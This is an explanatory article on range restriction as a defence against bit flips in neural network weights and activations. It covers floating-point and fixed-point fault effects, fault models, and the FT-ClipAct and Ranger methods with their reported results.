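# Clipping and Range Restriction of Neural Network Weights and Activations Against Bit Flips

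## How one flipped bit becomes a huge number

Range restriction techniques protect neural networks from hardware faults by keeping the numbers inside them within fixed limits. A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and a fault occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most flips barely change the number. But a flip in a high-order bit, which accounts for much of the number's size, can turn a small value into an enormous one, and that is sometimes enough to make an image classifier label a truck as a bird. Range restriction detects the faulty value by its size and replaces it with a harmless one.

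The usual natural cause of a flipped bit is a soft error, in which something such as a particle strike changes the bit without damaging the device. Ageing and manufacturing defects can also leave a memory cell permanently faulty, and an attacker can flip bits on purpose. Neural networks long had a reputation for tolerating such errors. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* by injecting thousands of single bit flips into four image classifiers. They found that the outcome depended heavily on which bit flipped and on how the hardware encoded its numbers.

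### Weights, activations and ReLU

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are set during training and then stored in memory, and adds up the products. It then applies an activation function to the sum and passes the result, called an activation, to the next layer. Many image classifiers use the activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so if a fault drives a sum up to 10^30, ReLU outputs 10^30, and the next layer multiplies it by more weights. The older function tanh, by contrast, keeps its output between −1 and 1.

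In a network without faults, weights cluster around zero. Activations grow larger but stay within a fairly stable range for each layer. In AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, Li and colleagues recorded values between about −692 and 663 in the first layer and between about −5.5 and 15.8 in the last. When they corrupted values stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, 80 per cent of those that changed the network's classification fell outside their layer's normal range, compared with 9.67 per cent of those that did no harm. A value's size is therefore a good clue that a fault is harmful, at least in that format.

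### The same fault in three number formats

The common 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold the exponent e and 23 hold the fraction m (also called the mantissa), and together they stand for

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The number 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2^−5, so its stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits changes the exponent to 11111010, or 250, and the number becomes 1.6 × 2^123, about 1.7 × 10^37.

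Flipping any other bit of 0.05 produces a far smaller number. A flip in the second exponent bit, from 1 to 0, divides the number by 2^64 and leaves practically zero. Flipping one of the two remaining 0s in the exponent gives 0.8 or 0.1. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. Counting exponent bits from p = 0 at the low end, a flip in bit p multiplies the number by 2^(2^p) if it goes from 0 to 1 and divides by the same factor if it goes from 1 to 0. For the top bit, p = 7, the factor is 2^128. A flip in the fraction changes the number by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size. The same arithmetic holds for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, because it keeps all eight exponent bits and shortens only the fraction.

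Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so a flip there always turns a 0 into a 1, which is the dangerous direction. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the weights of three image classifiers and found that this bit was always 0 and the next three were almost always 1. When they flipped one randomly chosen bit of a weight, the answer changed in 1.8 to 2.4 per cent of cases, depending on the network, and more than 99 per cent of those changes came from the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit only one time in 32, or 3.1 per cent, so the flips that hit it must have changed the answer more than half the time.

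Fixed-point numbers have no exponent, so the binary point stays in one place and each bit always has the same value. In a 32-bit layout with one sign bit, 15 integer bits and 16 fraction bits, the highest integer bit is worth 2^14, or 16,384. Flipping it from 0 to 1 changes 0.05 to 16,384.05. Small negative numbers can change by the same amount. In two's complement, the standard encoding for negative integers, their high bits are all 1s, so flipping the same bit to 0 changes −0.05 to −16,384.05.

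The damage depends on how many integer bits the number format has. Li and colleagues tried two 32-bit layouts, one with 21 integer bits and one with 5. The top integer bit is worth about a million in the wide layout and 16 in the narrow one. In CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, a flip in the 30th bit changed the answer 26.65 per cent of the time with the wide layout and 0.22 per cent with the narrow one. The wide layout can represent large values that the network never uses, and a flipped bit can turn a normal value into one of them.

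A bit flip can barely push a quantised weight outside its layer's normal range. Quantisation stores each weight as a small integer, here an 8-bit code from −128 to 127, and multiplies it by a scale factor that many weights share. If a layer's weights lie within ±0.5, the scale factor is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and a code of 5 stands for a weight of about 0.02. In binary, 5 is 00000101. The top bit of an 8-bit two's-complement number is worth −128, so flipping it gives 10000101, which is −123, and the weight changes from about 0.02 to −0.48.

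In a layer whose weights all lie within ±0.5, a simple comparison can find a faulty weight of 1.7 × 10^37 or 16,384. The third result, −0.48, lies within that range, and the layer may hold correct weights of the same size. No test of size can therefore identify it as faulty, even though the flip moved the weight by about 25 times its original magnitude. The error may still push a later activation out of range, where a check could catch it.

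Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, expected their method to work on 8-bit networks too, because a harmful fault has to cause a large deviation whatever the format. They tested it only on 32-bit and 16-bit fixed-point numbers. Their argument does not cover every case, since a deviation in a tightly scaled 8-bit layer can be large for the affected weight and still stay within the limits. Random flips seldom hurt 8-bit networks, however. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, collected results for six 8-bit image classifiers in which between 0.15 and 0.8 per cent of the faults injected into layer outputs reached the final answer.

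### Fault models

Researchers usually flip bits in software and observe the output, instead of waiting for cosmic rays to flip them. Their assumptions about which bits flip, and how many, are called the fault model. Results under one fault model are weak evidence of what would happen under another.

Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, flipped random bits in the stored weights at a set fault rate, which is the probability that any given bit is flipped. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights occupies 320 million bits, so a fault rate of 10^−7 means about 32 flips at once. Chen and colleagues assumed instead that the memory is already protected and that faults occur in the arithmetic units. Their standard experiment flips one random bit in one computed value per run of the network.

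In a bit-flip attack, the attacker targets the few bits that do the most harm, so a handful of flips can cause damage that a far larger number of random flips would not. The attacker may use Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and plans around it. A low average failure rate under random flips does not show that a network can withstand either kind of attacker.

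Damage also spreads differently from a flipped weight than from a flipped computed value, because image classifiers reuse their weights. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the nine weights by the nine numbers beneath them and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. A 224 × 224 image produces 50,176 sums, and nearly all of them use all nine weights. If one weight becomes 1.7 × 10^37, it ruins almost the whole feature map, except where the input beneath that weight is zero. Geissler and colleagues show that in a small network that reads handwritten digits, one oversized weight in the first layer distorts the maps that follow and makes the network read a 0 as a 7.

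A faulty activation, by contrast, starts as one wrong number among the 50,176 and spreads in the next layer, where several sums use it. With ten faults at once, all in sign or exponent bits, Geissler and colleagues saw wrong answers in at least 50 per cent of cases for weights and at least 32 per cent for activations. Weight faults also last longer. A program typically loads the weights once, so a corrupted weight affects every input until it is reloaded, while a corrupted activation is overwritten when the next input is processed.

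The distinction between the two is less clear in specialised chips, which store numbers in small local buffers for reuse. Li and colleagues point out that the hardware reads a fault in an arithmetic unit only once but may read a fault in a buffer many times. A single bad activation in a buffer can therefore quickly affect many calculations.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output that occurs without a crash or a warning, and the SDC rate is the share of injected faults that cause one. For a classifier, "wrong" normally means that the top-ranked label differs from the one the network gives without the fault. Li and colleagues also tried looser and stricter definitions, such as a change of more than 10 per cent in the confidence score. Networks that steer a car have no label to compare, so Chen and colleagues counted an SDC when the steering angle was off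 by more than a chosen threshold, which ranged from 15 to 120 degrees.

Geissler and colleagues counted only images that the network classified correctly before the fault, and they separately counted failures that produced infinity or the special value "not a number". These values can appear when very large numbers add up to more than the format can hold. They are not silent, because a system can detect them and stop or repeat the computation. SDC rates from different papers are hard to compare because of such differences in counting. Hoang and colleagues report classification accuracy at each fault rate instead of SDC rates.

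### Zeroing, saturating and profiling

Every method of range restriction needs a threshold, or bound, beyond which it treats a value as faulty, and a rule for what to do with such a value. Two rules dominate. Zeroing replaces the value with 0. With a lower bound T_low and an upper bound T_up:

zero(x) = x if T_low ≤ x ≤ T_up, otherwise 0

Saturating replaces the value with the bound it has crossed:

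saturate(x) = T_up if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; otherwise x

After ReLU, the lower bound is 0. Suppose the upper bound is 45 and a fault produces an activation of 10^37. Zeroing replaces it with 0, and saturating replaces it with 45. Which replacement does less harm depends on the network and the kind of fault. Neither rule changes an activation that should have been 3 and has become 30, because 30 is below the upper bound. Hoang and colleagues use "clipping" to mean zeroing, but elsewhere it often means saturating.

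The threshold usually comes from profiling, which involves running a fault-free model on sample data and recording the range of activations in each layer. Geissler and colleagues ran about 143,000 training images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, through each of their networks. The largest activation in each layer ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16, two standard image classifiers, so a single bound for all layers would be far too loose for most of them. The researchers then checked that no fault-free activation crossed its bound on their test images. Profiling happens once, before deployment, and requires no retraining.

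### Error-correcting codes and redundancy

An error-correcting code (ECC) is a general remedy for bit flips. It adds extra bits that let the hardware detect whether a block of memory has changed and, within limits, find which bit is wrong. The most common kind corrects any single flip in a block and detects any two. The correction doesn't depend on what the bits represent, so it works equally well on the 8-bit weight that went from 0.02 to −0.48 and the floating-point weight that became huge.

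Error-correcting codes take up memory and can correct only a limited number of wrong bits. According to Ko and colleagues, modern graphics processors (GPUs) set aside 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, while a single defective driver circuit in the memory can corrupt 32 bits together. They cite a 54-day training run of the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, during which Meta counted 72 interruptions from memory errors that the code could not correct, about one every 18 hours. Smaller devices often protect only selected parts of their memory to save chip area and computation. Error-correcting codes for memory also can't correct errors that occur inside an arithmetic unit.

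Redundancy also covers that case. Triple modular redundancy runs the same computation on three copies of the hardware and takes the majority result, which triples the cost. With only two copies, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which copy is wrong. Hoang and colleagues report that Tesla uses this cheaper arrangement in its self-driving hardware.

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 calls for fewer than 10 failures per billion hours from the whole chip. Li and colleagues estimated that Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, could exceed that limit by orders of magnitude without protection. Chen and colleagues use an estimate that a self-driving car must process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds, and a fast object detector of 2020 already needed 25.5. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds for any protection, which is too little to run the network a second time on the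 same hardware. Range restriction needs only a comparison or two for each value it checks, plus memory for the bounds.

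## FT-ClipAct: setting oversized activations to zero

FT-ClipAct protects an already trained image classifier against flipped bits in its stored weights. Hoang and colleagues posted it in December 2019 and presented it at the DATE conference in 2020. The method leaves the weights unchanged and replaces each ReLU with a version that outputs 0 when its input exceeds a threshold, which is tuned separately for each layer.

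Retraining a network can also make it tolerate faults, but this requires the training images. A company that buys a trained network may never receive them, because the seller treats them as valuable property. Retraining for each chip would also be expensive, and it can't help with faults that first appear after the chip is in use. FT-ClipAct needs only a small part of the validation set, the labelled images held back from training.

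### How a flipped weight takes over a sum

Hoang and colleagues first flipped random bits in the weights of an AlexNet, one layer at a time. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a fault rate of 10^−7 the activations stayed small, but at higher rates the largest activation jumped to nearly the biggest number a 32-bit float can hold.

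| Layer of AlexNet | Largest activation at a fault rate of 10^−7 | Higher fault rate | Largest activation at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (convolutional) | 1.986 | 10^−4 | 9.2 × 10^37 |
| Fifth (convolutional) | 16.9 | 5 × 10^−6 | 2.2 × 10^36 |
| Sixth (fully connected) | 86.9 | 5 × 10^−7 | 2.3 × 10^38 |

Weights near zero have a 0 in their top exponent bit, and flipping that bit makes a weight enormous. The layer then multiplies that weight by an ordinary input and adds the product to the others. A 32-bit float keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding 3 or 300 to 10^37 doesn't change it, and the healthy weights no longer affect the sum.

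As the fault rate rises, accuracy stays close to the fault-free level for a while and then drops sharply, because most flips land on bits that hardly matter. The expected number of flipped top exponent bits in a layer is the number of weights times the fault rate. At a fault rate of 10^−7, that is 0.001 for a layer of 10,000 weights and 1 for a layer of 10 million. Large layers therefore tend to fail at lower fault rates than small ones. Hoang and colleagues attribute the differences between AlexNet's layers to layer size and to the number of layers between each one and the output.

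### The clipped ReLU

The replacement activation function has a single parameter, the threshold T:

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, otherwise 0

This is the zeroing rule with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of T. It also turns infinity into 0. Hoang and colleagues note that designers could apply the same clipping to other activation functions, such as Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative input through.

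FT-ClipAct takes the idea of setting oversized activations to zero from two established techniques. Pruning permanently removes weights that contribute little, and dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Networks still work well after either one, which suggests that they don't need all of their activations.

Suppose the top exponent bit flips in a positive weight in a convolutional layer after the first layer. The inputs to that weight come from an earlier ReLU, so none of them is negative. Wherever the input is above zero, the sum becomes huge and positive, and the clipped ReLU replaces it with 0. Nearly the whole feature map becomes 0, much as if the weights that produce it had been pruned. An ordinary ReLU already outputs 0 when the faulty weight is negative, because the sums become hugely negative, and clipping extends this protection to positive weights.

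FT-ClipAct zeroes every activation above T, including correct ones. An unusually strong activation may be good evidence of what the image shows, and zeroing it discards that evidence. Chen and colleagues, who prefer saturating, tried zeroing on VGG-16 and got wrong answers for three of five inputs, though that is a very small sample. The choice of T therefore matters a good deal.

### Three steps

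Hoang and colleagues first profile the network on part of the validation set. They call the largest activation in each layer ACT_max.

FT-ClipAct then replaces every ReLU with the clipped version and sets each layer's threshold to its ACT_max. At this point the network behaves as before on the profiling images, since none of their activations exceeds a threshold.

In the last step, FT-ClipAct lowers the thresholds one layer at a time. For each layer, it starts again from the network produced by the second step, injects faults, and searches for the T that gives the best accuracy across a range of fault rates. Because it tunes each layer separately, it never tests whether a different combination of thresholds would work better.

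### Scoring a threshold

Tuning requires a single measure of how well a threshold works. Hoang and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against fault rate. They measure accuracy at several fault rates rather than one because the rate in real hardware varies. They rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, so a network with 100 per cent accuracy at every rate would score 1.

They compute the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If r_k is the k-th rescaled fault rate and a_k is the accuracy there, then

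AUC = Σ (r_{k+1} − r_k) × (a_k + a_{k+1}) / 2

Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.73 without faults, 0.60 in the middle of the range and 0.20 at the top. The first half contributes 0.5 × (0.73 + 0.60)/2 = 0.3325 and the second contributes 0.5 × (0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.2, so the score is 0.5325.

The AlexNet in FT-ClipAct started at 72.8 per cent accuracy, so it can't score much above 0.728. For faults in its fourth layer, the best threshold was 5.3923, which gave a score of 0.6769, about 93 per cent of 0.728.

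The score also depends on the range of fault rates that the designer chooses. In a range from 0 to 10^−5, rates below 10^−6 take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so the tuning gives most of the weight to higher rates, even if they will rarely occur in the hardware.

### Why the best threshold lies below the maximum

Hoang and colleagues plotted the score against T for the fourth layer. The curve was flat for T above ACT_max, rose to a peak as T fell below ACT_max, and then dropped steeply. They report that the peak always lay below ACT_max, but they do not derive this result.

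A trade-off probably explains why accuracy peaks at a threshold below ACT_max. Above ACT_max, moving the threshold changes little, because a flipped top exponent bit usually produces a number so large that T = 20 and T = 200 both catch it. Below ACT_max, the clipped ReLU starts to catch smaller errors too, such as an activation that should have been 1 and has become 8. It also sets some correct activations to zero, but only a few at first, since ACT_max is the single highest value from the whole profiling run. As T falls further, more and more correct activations are lost, which lowers accuracy even without a fault. Below the peak, this harm outweighs the benefit of catching more errors.

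Even with thresholds above ACT_max, networks scored far higher than with an ordinary, unbounded ReLU. Part of the protection therefore comes from having any bound, and tuning the threshold adds to it.

### The interval search by hand

Testing every possible threshold would take too long because each score requires many runs with injected faults. Hoang and colleagues instead narrow the range of thresholds step by step. They divide the range into three equal parts, compute the score at the four boundaries, keep only the parts next to the best boundary, and repeat.

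Suppose ACT_max is 9. The search goes as follows:

1. The range is 0 to 9, so the search tests 0, 3, 6 and 9. A threshold of 0 blanks the whole layer, so it scores about as badly as guessing. If 3 scores best, the search keeps the parts on either side of it, from 0 to 6.
2. It tests 0, 2, 4 and 6. If 4 scores best, it keeps 2 to 6.
3. It tests 2, 3.33, 4.67 and 6, and continues in the same way.

When an inner boundary scores best, the search keeps two-thirds of the range, so ten such rounds would shrink a range of 9 to about 0.16. When an end of the range scores best, the search keeps only the third next to it. For example, if 9 had scored best in the first round, the search would have continued between 6 and 9.

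The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if it has completed a minimum number of rounds and neighbouring boundaries score almost the same. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm uses the last four scores only to decide whether to stop, and returns the winner of the round before. If the example ended after the third round, the threshold would be 4.

The search reliably finds the best threshold only if the curve has a single peak. The peak then lies next to the best of the four boundaries, so the search never discards it. If the curve has two peaks, the search can discard the higher one. Suppose thresholds of 0, 3, 6 and 9 score 0.10, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and a narrow second peak at 7.5 reaches 0.65. The search keeps the range from 0 to 6 and never tests 7.5, so it returns a usable threshold but not the best one.

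Hoang and colleagues say that the curves are always bell-shaped, but they show only the one for AlexNet's fourth layer. Random fault injection also makes each score slightly noisy, so a smooth curve can appear to have small extra peaks. A coarse sweep of the whole range before the search would reduce the risk but require more test runs.

### Results on AlexNet and VGG-16

Hoang and colleagues tested the finished method on AlexNet and VGG-16, both adapted to CIFAR-10. AlexNet has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and this version of VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Without faults, AlexNet's accuracy was 72.8 per cent and VGG-16's was 82.8 per cent. For AlexNet, the researchers averaged 50 runs at each fault rate. They measured accuracy on test images they had not used for tuning.

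At a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7, AlexNet with clipping averaged 69.36 per cent and the unprotected network 51.16 per cent. The worst runs differed far more:

| Fault rate | Worst accuracy of unprotected AlexNet | Worst accuracy of AlexNet with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 41.93% | close to 72.8% |
| 5 × 10^−8 | 13.66% | close to 72.8% |

Always naming the same class would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so at 13.66 per cent accuracy the network had practically stopped working. Average accuracy can hide such failures. In a network with 10 million weights, a fault rate of 5 × 10^−8 flips an average of 0.5 top exponent bits per run. About six runs in ten would have no such flip and would probably go well, while a single flip could ruin one of the others. For a safety-critical system, the improvement in the worst case matters more than the 18-point gain in average accuracy at the higher fault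 rate.

Hoang and colleagues report an "18.19%" improvement at a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7, but this is a difference in percentage points. Relative to 51.16 per cent, the improvement is about 36 per cent. For VGG-16 they report gains of 69.49 per cent at 5 × 10^−7 and 68.92 per cent at 10^−5. If these are also percentage points, the unprotected network must have been close to guessing at both rates, since the fault-free network reached only 82.8 per cent, and the protected network must still have reached about 79 per cent at the higher rate.

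The AUC gains, by contrast, are relative. AlexNet's AUC rose by 173.32 per cent over fault rates from 0 to 10^−5, to about 2.7 times the unprotected value. For VGG-16, FT-ClipAct reports a rise of 654.91 per cent, which would make the protected AUC about 7.5 times the unprotected one. It gives this figure for a single fault rate, 5 × 10^−7, although an AUC has to be calculated over a range of rates. Since VGG-16's AUC can hardly exceed 0.828, the unprotected AUC can't have been much more than 0.11. The percentage is so large mainly because the unprotected network's accuracy had collapsed over almost the entire range.

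Both networks in these experiments are old designs, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes of small images, so the results may not hold for larger models and harder tasks. Hoang and colleagues compared their method only with unprotected networks, and they published no measurements of latency or energy use. They also do not discuss faults in the last layer. In a standard AlexNet, that layer has no ReLU to replace, so an oversized weight there can directly distort a class's score. *FitAct* (2021) argues that methods of this kind miss many faults because a single bound rarely suits every neuron in a layer.

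### Clipping in 8-bit networks

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) presents a way to repair 8-bit networks as they run and compares it with other methods, including clipping. Its version of clipping saturates both weights and activations at the largest values seen in a fault-free run, whereas FT-ClipAct zeroes activations above a tuned threshold. The paper cites FT-ClipAct but does not test it.

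Ma and Bloom tested six small regression networks, which predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. For each method, they added up how far faults raised the prediction error above the best fault-free level, over a wide range of fault intensities, and divided this total by the unprotected network's total. A ratio of 1 means no benefit. Clipping had a median ratio of 1.00, and its best on any dataset was 0.94.

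The 8-bit format largely explains this failure, because almost no corrupted activations in that format can exceed a bound set at the observed maximum. Ma and Bloom also argue that clipping suits regression poorly. A classifier gives the right answer as long as the correct class has the highest score, but a regression network's output depends on the exact size of its activations.

They tested one form of zeroing, in a simplified copy of an earlier method, RedNet. The copy compresses activations with a logarithm and zeroes those above a fixed cut-off of 6. Its median was 0.90, a modest benefit, but this may not come from zeroing, because the logarithm also changes how the network processes uncorrupted values.

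None of this contradicts the results on AlexNet and VGG-16, where flipped exponent bits created activations of 10^36 and more. Ma and Bloom also corrupted a larger share of the weight bits, from one in 10,000 to all of them, while Hoang and colleagues evaluated AlexNet only up to one flipped bit in 100,000. Neither paper tested whether a tuned threshold below ACT_max would help an 8-bit classifier.

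## Ranger: capping activations at their observed maximum

Ranger protects a trained network against errors in its calculations by capping each activation at the largest value that its layer produced during profiling. FT-ClipAct instead sets out-of-range activations to zero. Chen and colleagues presented Ranger at the DSN conference in 2021. It grew out of a fault detector that two of them had helped design a few years earlier.

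### The symptom detector

In 2017, Li and colleagues proposed a detector that treats an unusually large activation as a sign of a fault. A designer first runs the network on representative inputs, records the lowest and highest values in each layer, and extends both limits by 10 per cent to reduce false alarms. In AlexNet's last layer, for example, the range of −5.5 to 15.8 becomes about −6.1 to 17.4. Each layer's outputs stay in a shared buffer while the accelerator chip computes the next layer, so the host processor can check them without delaying the chip.

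Li and colleagues injected 180,000 single bit flips into three image classifiers, and the detector caught 92.5 per cent of the flips that changed the answer. This figure reflects the conditions that suit the detector best, because the experiment left out a small fourth network and two narrow fixed-point formats, in which harmful errors often stay within the normal range.

Li and colleagues also report a precision of 90.21 per cent. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are justified, but they calculated it as 1 minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless and set off the alarm. The detector raised about 9.8 false alarms for every 100 injected faults. If 2 of those 100 faults were harmful, it would catch about 1.85 of them, and 84 per cent of its alarms would be false. Chen and colleagues put the detector's false-positive rate at "over 30%" without defining the rate,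 so their figure is not directly comparable with the original precision.

An alarm doesn't repair the error, so the system has to run the network again to get the right answer. A false alarm takes as much time as a real one. Li and colleagues had not published the detector's runtime overhead, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt it and measured 74.48 per cent. That would add about 19 milliseconds per frame to the fast object detector of 2020, which has only 7.5 milliseconds to spare.

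Ranger makes much the same comparison but caps the value and continues. If a correct activation exceeds the bound, Ranger removes only the excess, and the network doesn't have to run again.

### Why a smaller error should do less harm

Ranger relies on monotonicity. A function is monotonic if it never switches between rising and falling as its input increases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *BinFI* that most operations commonly used in neural networks are monotonic, including ReLU and multiplication by a weight. Multiplying by a weight of −0.5, for instance, turns an error of 1,000 into −500 and an error of 10 into −5, so the larger error remains larger in size.

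They combined all the operations between a fault and the network's output into one error-propagation function, EP. Its input is the deviation that the fault causes where it occurs, and its output is the resulting deviation in the network's answer. If EP is monotonic, then for any two deviations x and y with the same sign, both well away from zero and x the larger in size,

|EP(x)| ≥ |EP(y)|

Only a large error at the source can therefore cause a large error in the answer, and shrinking the source error can't make the answer worse. The argument also depends on networks tolerating small errors. Chen and colleagues compare capping to moving a fault from a high-order bit to a low-order one.

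These premises don't establish how small an error must be for the network to tolerate it. If a layer's bound is 360, a fault can still turn a 0 into 360, and only an experiment can show whether that error is small enough.

The size of the error matters here, rather than the position of the flipped bit. *TreeFI* (2026) describes flipping one of two exponent bits in activations of ResNet8, a small classifier, with 65,536 injections per bit. The effect on accuracy depended strongly on the activation's original value.

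### Where the argument is only approximate

A network built from monotonic operations need not be monotonic as a whole. An error can reach the output along several paths, and its effects can cancel out. Chen and colleagues give this example in the 2019 paper:

EP(x) = 2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

A deviation of 2 gives an output error of 0 because the two terms cancel, while a deviation of 0.5 gives an error of −0.5. Cutting the deviation from 2 to 0.5 would therefore create an output error. The cap works as intended for large deviations. For example, cutting a deviation from 1,000 to 10 reduces the output error from 998 to 8.

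Chen and colleagues call such functions "approximately monotonic". Their loose definition requires only that the function be monotonic over some non-trivial interval. ResNet has double paths of this kind because each residual block adds its input, sometimes multiplied by weights, to its output. Chen and colleagues argue that the exceptions mostly involve small deviations, which seldom change the answer.

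They tested the approximation with a tool that searches for the harmful bits in a value. The tool flips a bit near the middle. If the answer changes, it treats all larger errors in the same direction as harmful too. Otherwise, it treats all smaller ones as harmless. It repeats this on the remaining bits. The researchers compared its results with those from flipping every bit in turn. In two steering networks and two image classifiers, the tool found 99.56 per cent of the harmful bits on average, and 99.63 per cent of the bits it marked as harmful were harmful.

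This is good evidence that larger errors usually do more harm, although the test covered only selected operations in these four networks, with ten inputs per network. In VGG16, the researchers tested only the first 100 values of each chosen operation, because flipping every bit in one operation's output would have taken more than 276,525 hours for a single image.

The approximation fails more often in networks with local response normalisation, which rescales each activation according to the activations around it, so a larger input can produce a smaller output. In an AlexNet with such layers, the tool still found 98.8 per cent of the harmful bits, but only 76.4 per cent of the bits it marked were harmful. For the rest, a larger error did no harm although a smaller one did, so capping an error in such a network could occasionally make its effect worse. However, Li and colleagues found in 2017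 that these layers reduce large errors by themselves, and newer networks mostly use batch normalisation, which is monotonic after training.

### The algorithm

Ranger needs no retraining. It inserts the limits into a finished network as follows:

1. Run the fault-free network on a random 20 per cent of the training data and record the lowest and highest output of each activation layer.
2. Go through the network's operations in order and saturate the output of every activation layer at its recorded bounds.
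3. If the operation after an activation layer is max pooling, average pooling or reshaping, saturate its output at the same bounds.
4. If the next operation is a concatenation of two activation layers, use the smaller of their lower bounds and the larger of their upper bounds.

Ranger can reuse the earlier bounds after pooling, reshaping or concatenation, because none of these operations can produce a number outside the range of its inputs. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small patch of a feature map, and average pooling takes the mean. Reshaping rearranges numbers, and concatenation joins the outputs of two layers. Ranger can't reuse the bounds after a convolution, which adds up many products and can exceed the range of its inputs.

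An activation function with built-in limits, such as tanh, needs no profiling. For VGG16, the largest network in the tests, profiling on 186,056 images took about an hour. The recorded maxima settled quickly as the number of images grew. On images not used for profiling, fault-free values exceeded a bound in 5 of 50,000 cases, and none of the eight networks lost accuracy.

Chen and colleagues implemented Ranger for TensorFlow, a machine learning framework. A script adds a minimum and a maximum operation wherever a limit applies. The user supplies only the bounds and the name of the activation function.

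### Why pooling needs its own limit

Limiting only the activation layers would not fully protect the network, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with two ReLU layers. The first has an upper bound of 10 and the second 1,000. A max-pooling step and a convolution that copies its input to n outputs sit between them. The inputs are 1 and 2, so the correct pooled value is 2, but a fault adds 1,024 to it.

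| Case | Value after pooling | Each of the n values after the second ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2 | 2 |
| Fault, limits on the ReLUs only | 1,026 | 1,000 |
| Fault, limit on pooling as well | 10 | 10 |

This fault occurs after the first ReLU has finished, so that layer can't catch it. The convolution copies the error to all n outputs, and the second ReLU's bound is too loose to reduce it much. A limit on the pooling step reduces the error in every output from 998 to 8.

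If a fault occurs in the convolution itself, Ranger still doesn't limit the value until the second ReLU, where it would reduce 1,026 only to 1,000. Concatenation also loosens the limits. If one layer has an upper bound of 20 and the other has 35, the joined output has a bound of 35, so a fault during the concatenation can raise one of the first layer's values as high as 35.

### How Chen and colleagues tested it

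They tested Ranger on eight convolutional networks, six of which classify images and two of which steer a car from camera images. The classifiers ranged from LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, to VGG16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The steering networks were Nvidia's Dave and one from the company Comma.ai. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues later judged Ranger's protection insufficient for language models.

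Chen and colleagues assumed that memory was protected, so in each run they flipped a single random bit in a computed value. For each network, they chose ten inputs that it handled correctly without a fault. They injected 5,000 faults per network, or 3,000 for the slower ImageNet networks.

Chen and colleagues excluded the last fully connected layer because its values feed directly into the answer and limiting them had not helped. In VGG16 this layer accounts for only 0.0047 per cent of the values that a fault could hit, so leaving it out hardly changes the average. A real system would still need to protect it, and they suggest computing it twice.

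Ten inputs is a small sample. The published error margins, at most 1.46 percentage points for the classifiers, come from thousands of random flips, so they give little idea of how much the rates would vary with other images.

### Results for classifiers

Ranger reduced the average SDC rate of the six classifiers from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent. LeNet's rate fell from about 20 per cent to zero in the recorded runs. Chen and colleagues report the improvement as 97.05 per cent coverage, with a computing overhead of about half a per cent. This coverage is 1 − 0.44/14.92, so it applies only to the classifiers.

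These tests used 32-bit fixed-point numbers. With 16-bit numbers that had 14 integer bits, Ranger reduced the average failure rate across all eight networks from 15.11 to 0.93 per cent. Such a wide range allows large errors. A network using a format with a narrower range would fail less often without protection, so Ranger would have less to improve.

The replacement value may not matter much for a classifier. In another experiment with 1,000 faults, Chen and colleagues replaced each out-of-range value with a random number between 0 and the bound. Some of the wrong labels changed, but accuracy was the same as with saturation. They preferred saturation because it always gives the same result for the same fault, which makes a safety-critical system more predictable.

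### Results for steering

In one example, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. With Ranger, the network produced 156.91 degrees, which is close enough to steer by. The rates below are averages over four error thresholds, from 15 to 120 degrees.

| Steering network | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Dave | 20.42% | 7.35% |

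Ranger removed 98 per cent of the failures in the Comma.ai network but only 64 per cent in Dave. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Dave's use of an arctangent function to output the angle in radians, whereas Comma.ai's network outputs degrees. The function's results lie between −π/2 and π/2, and according to Chen and colleagues, even a small error in its input causes a large error in the angle.

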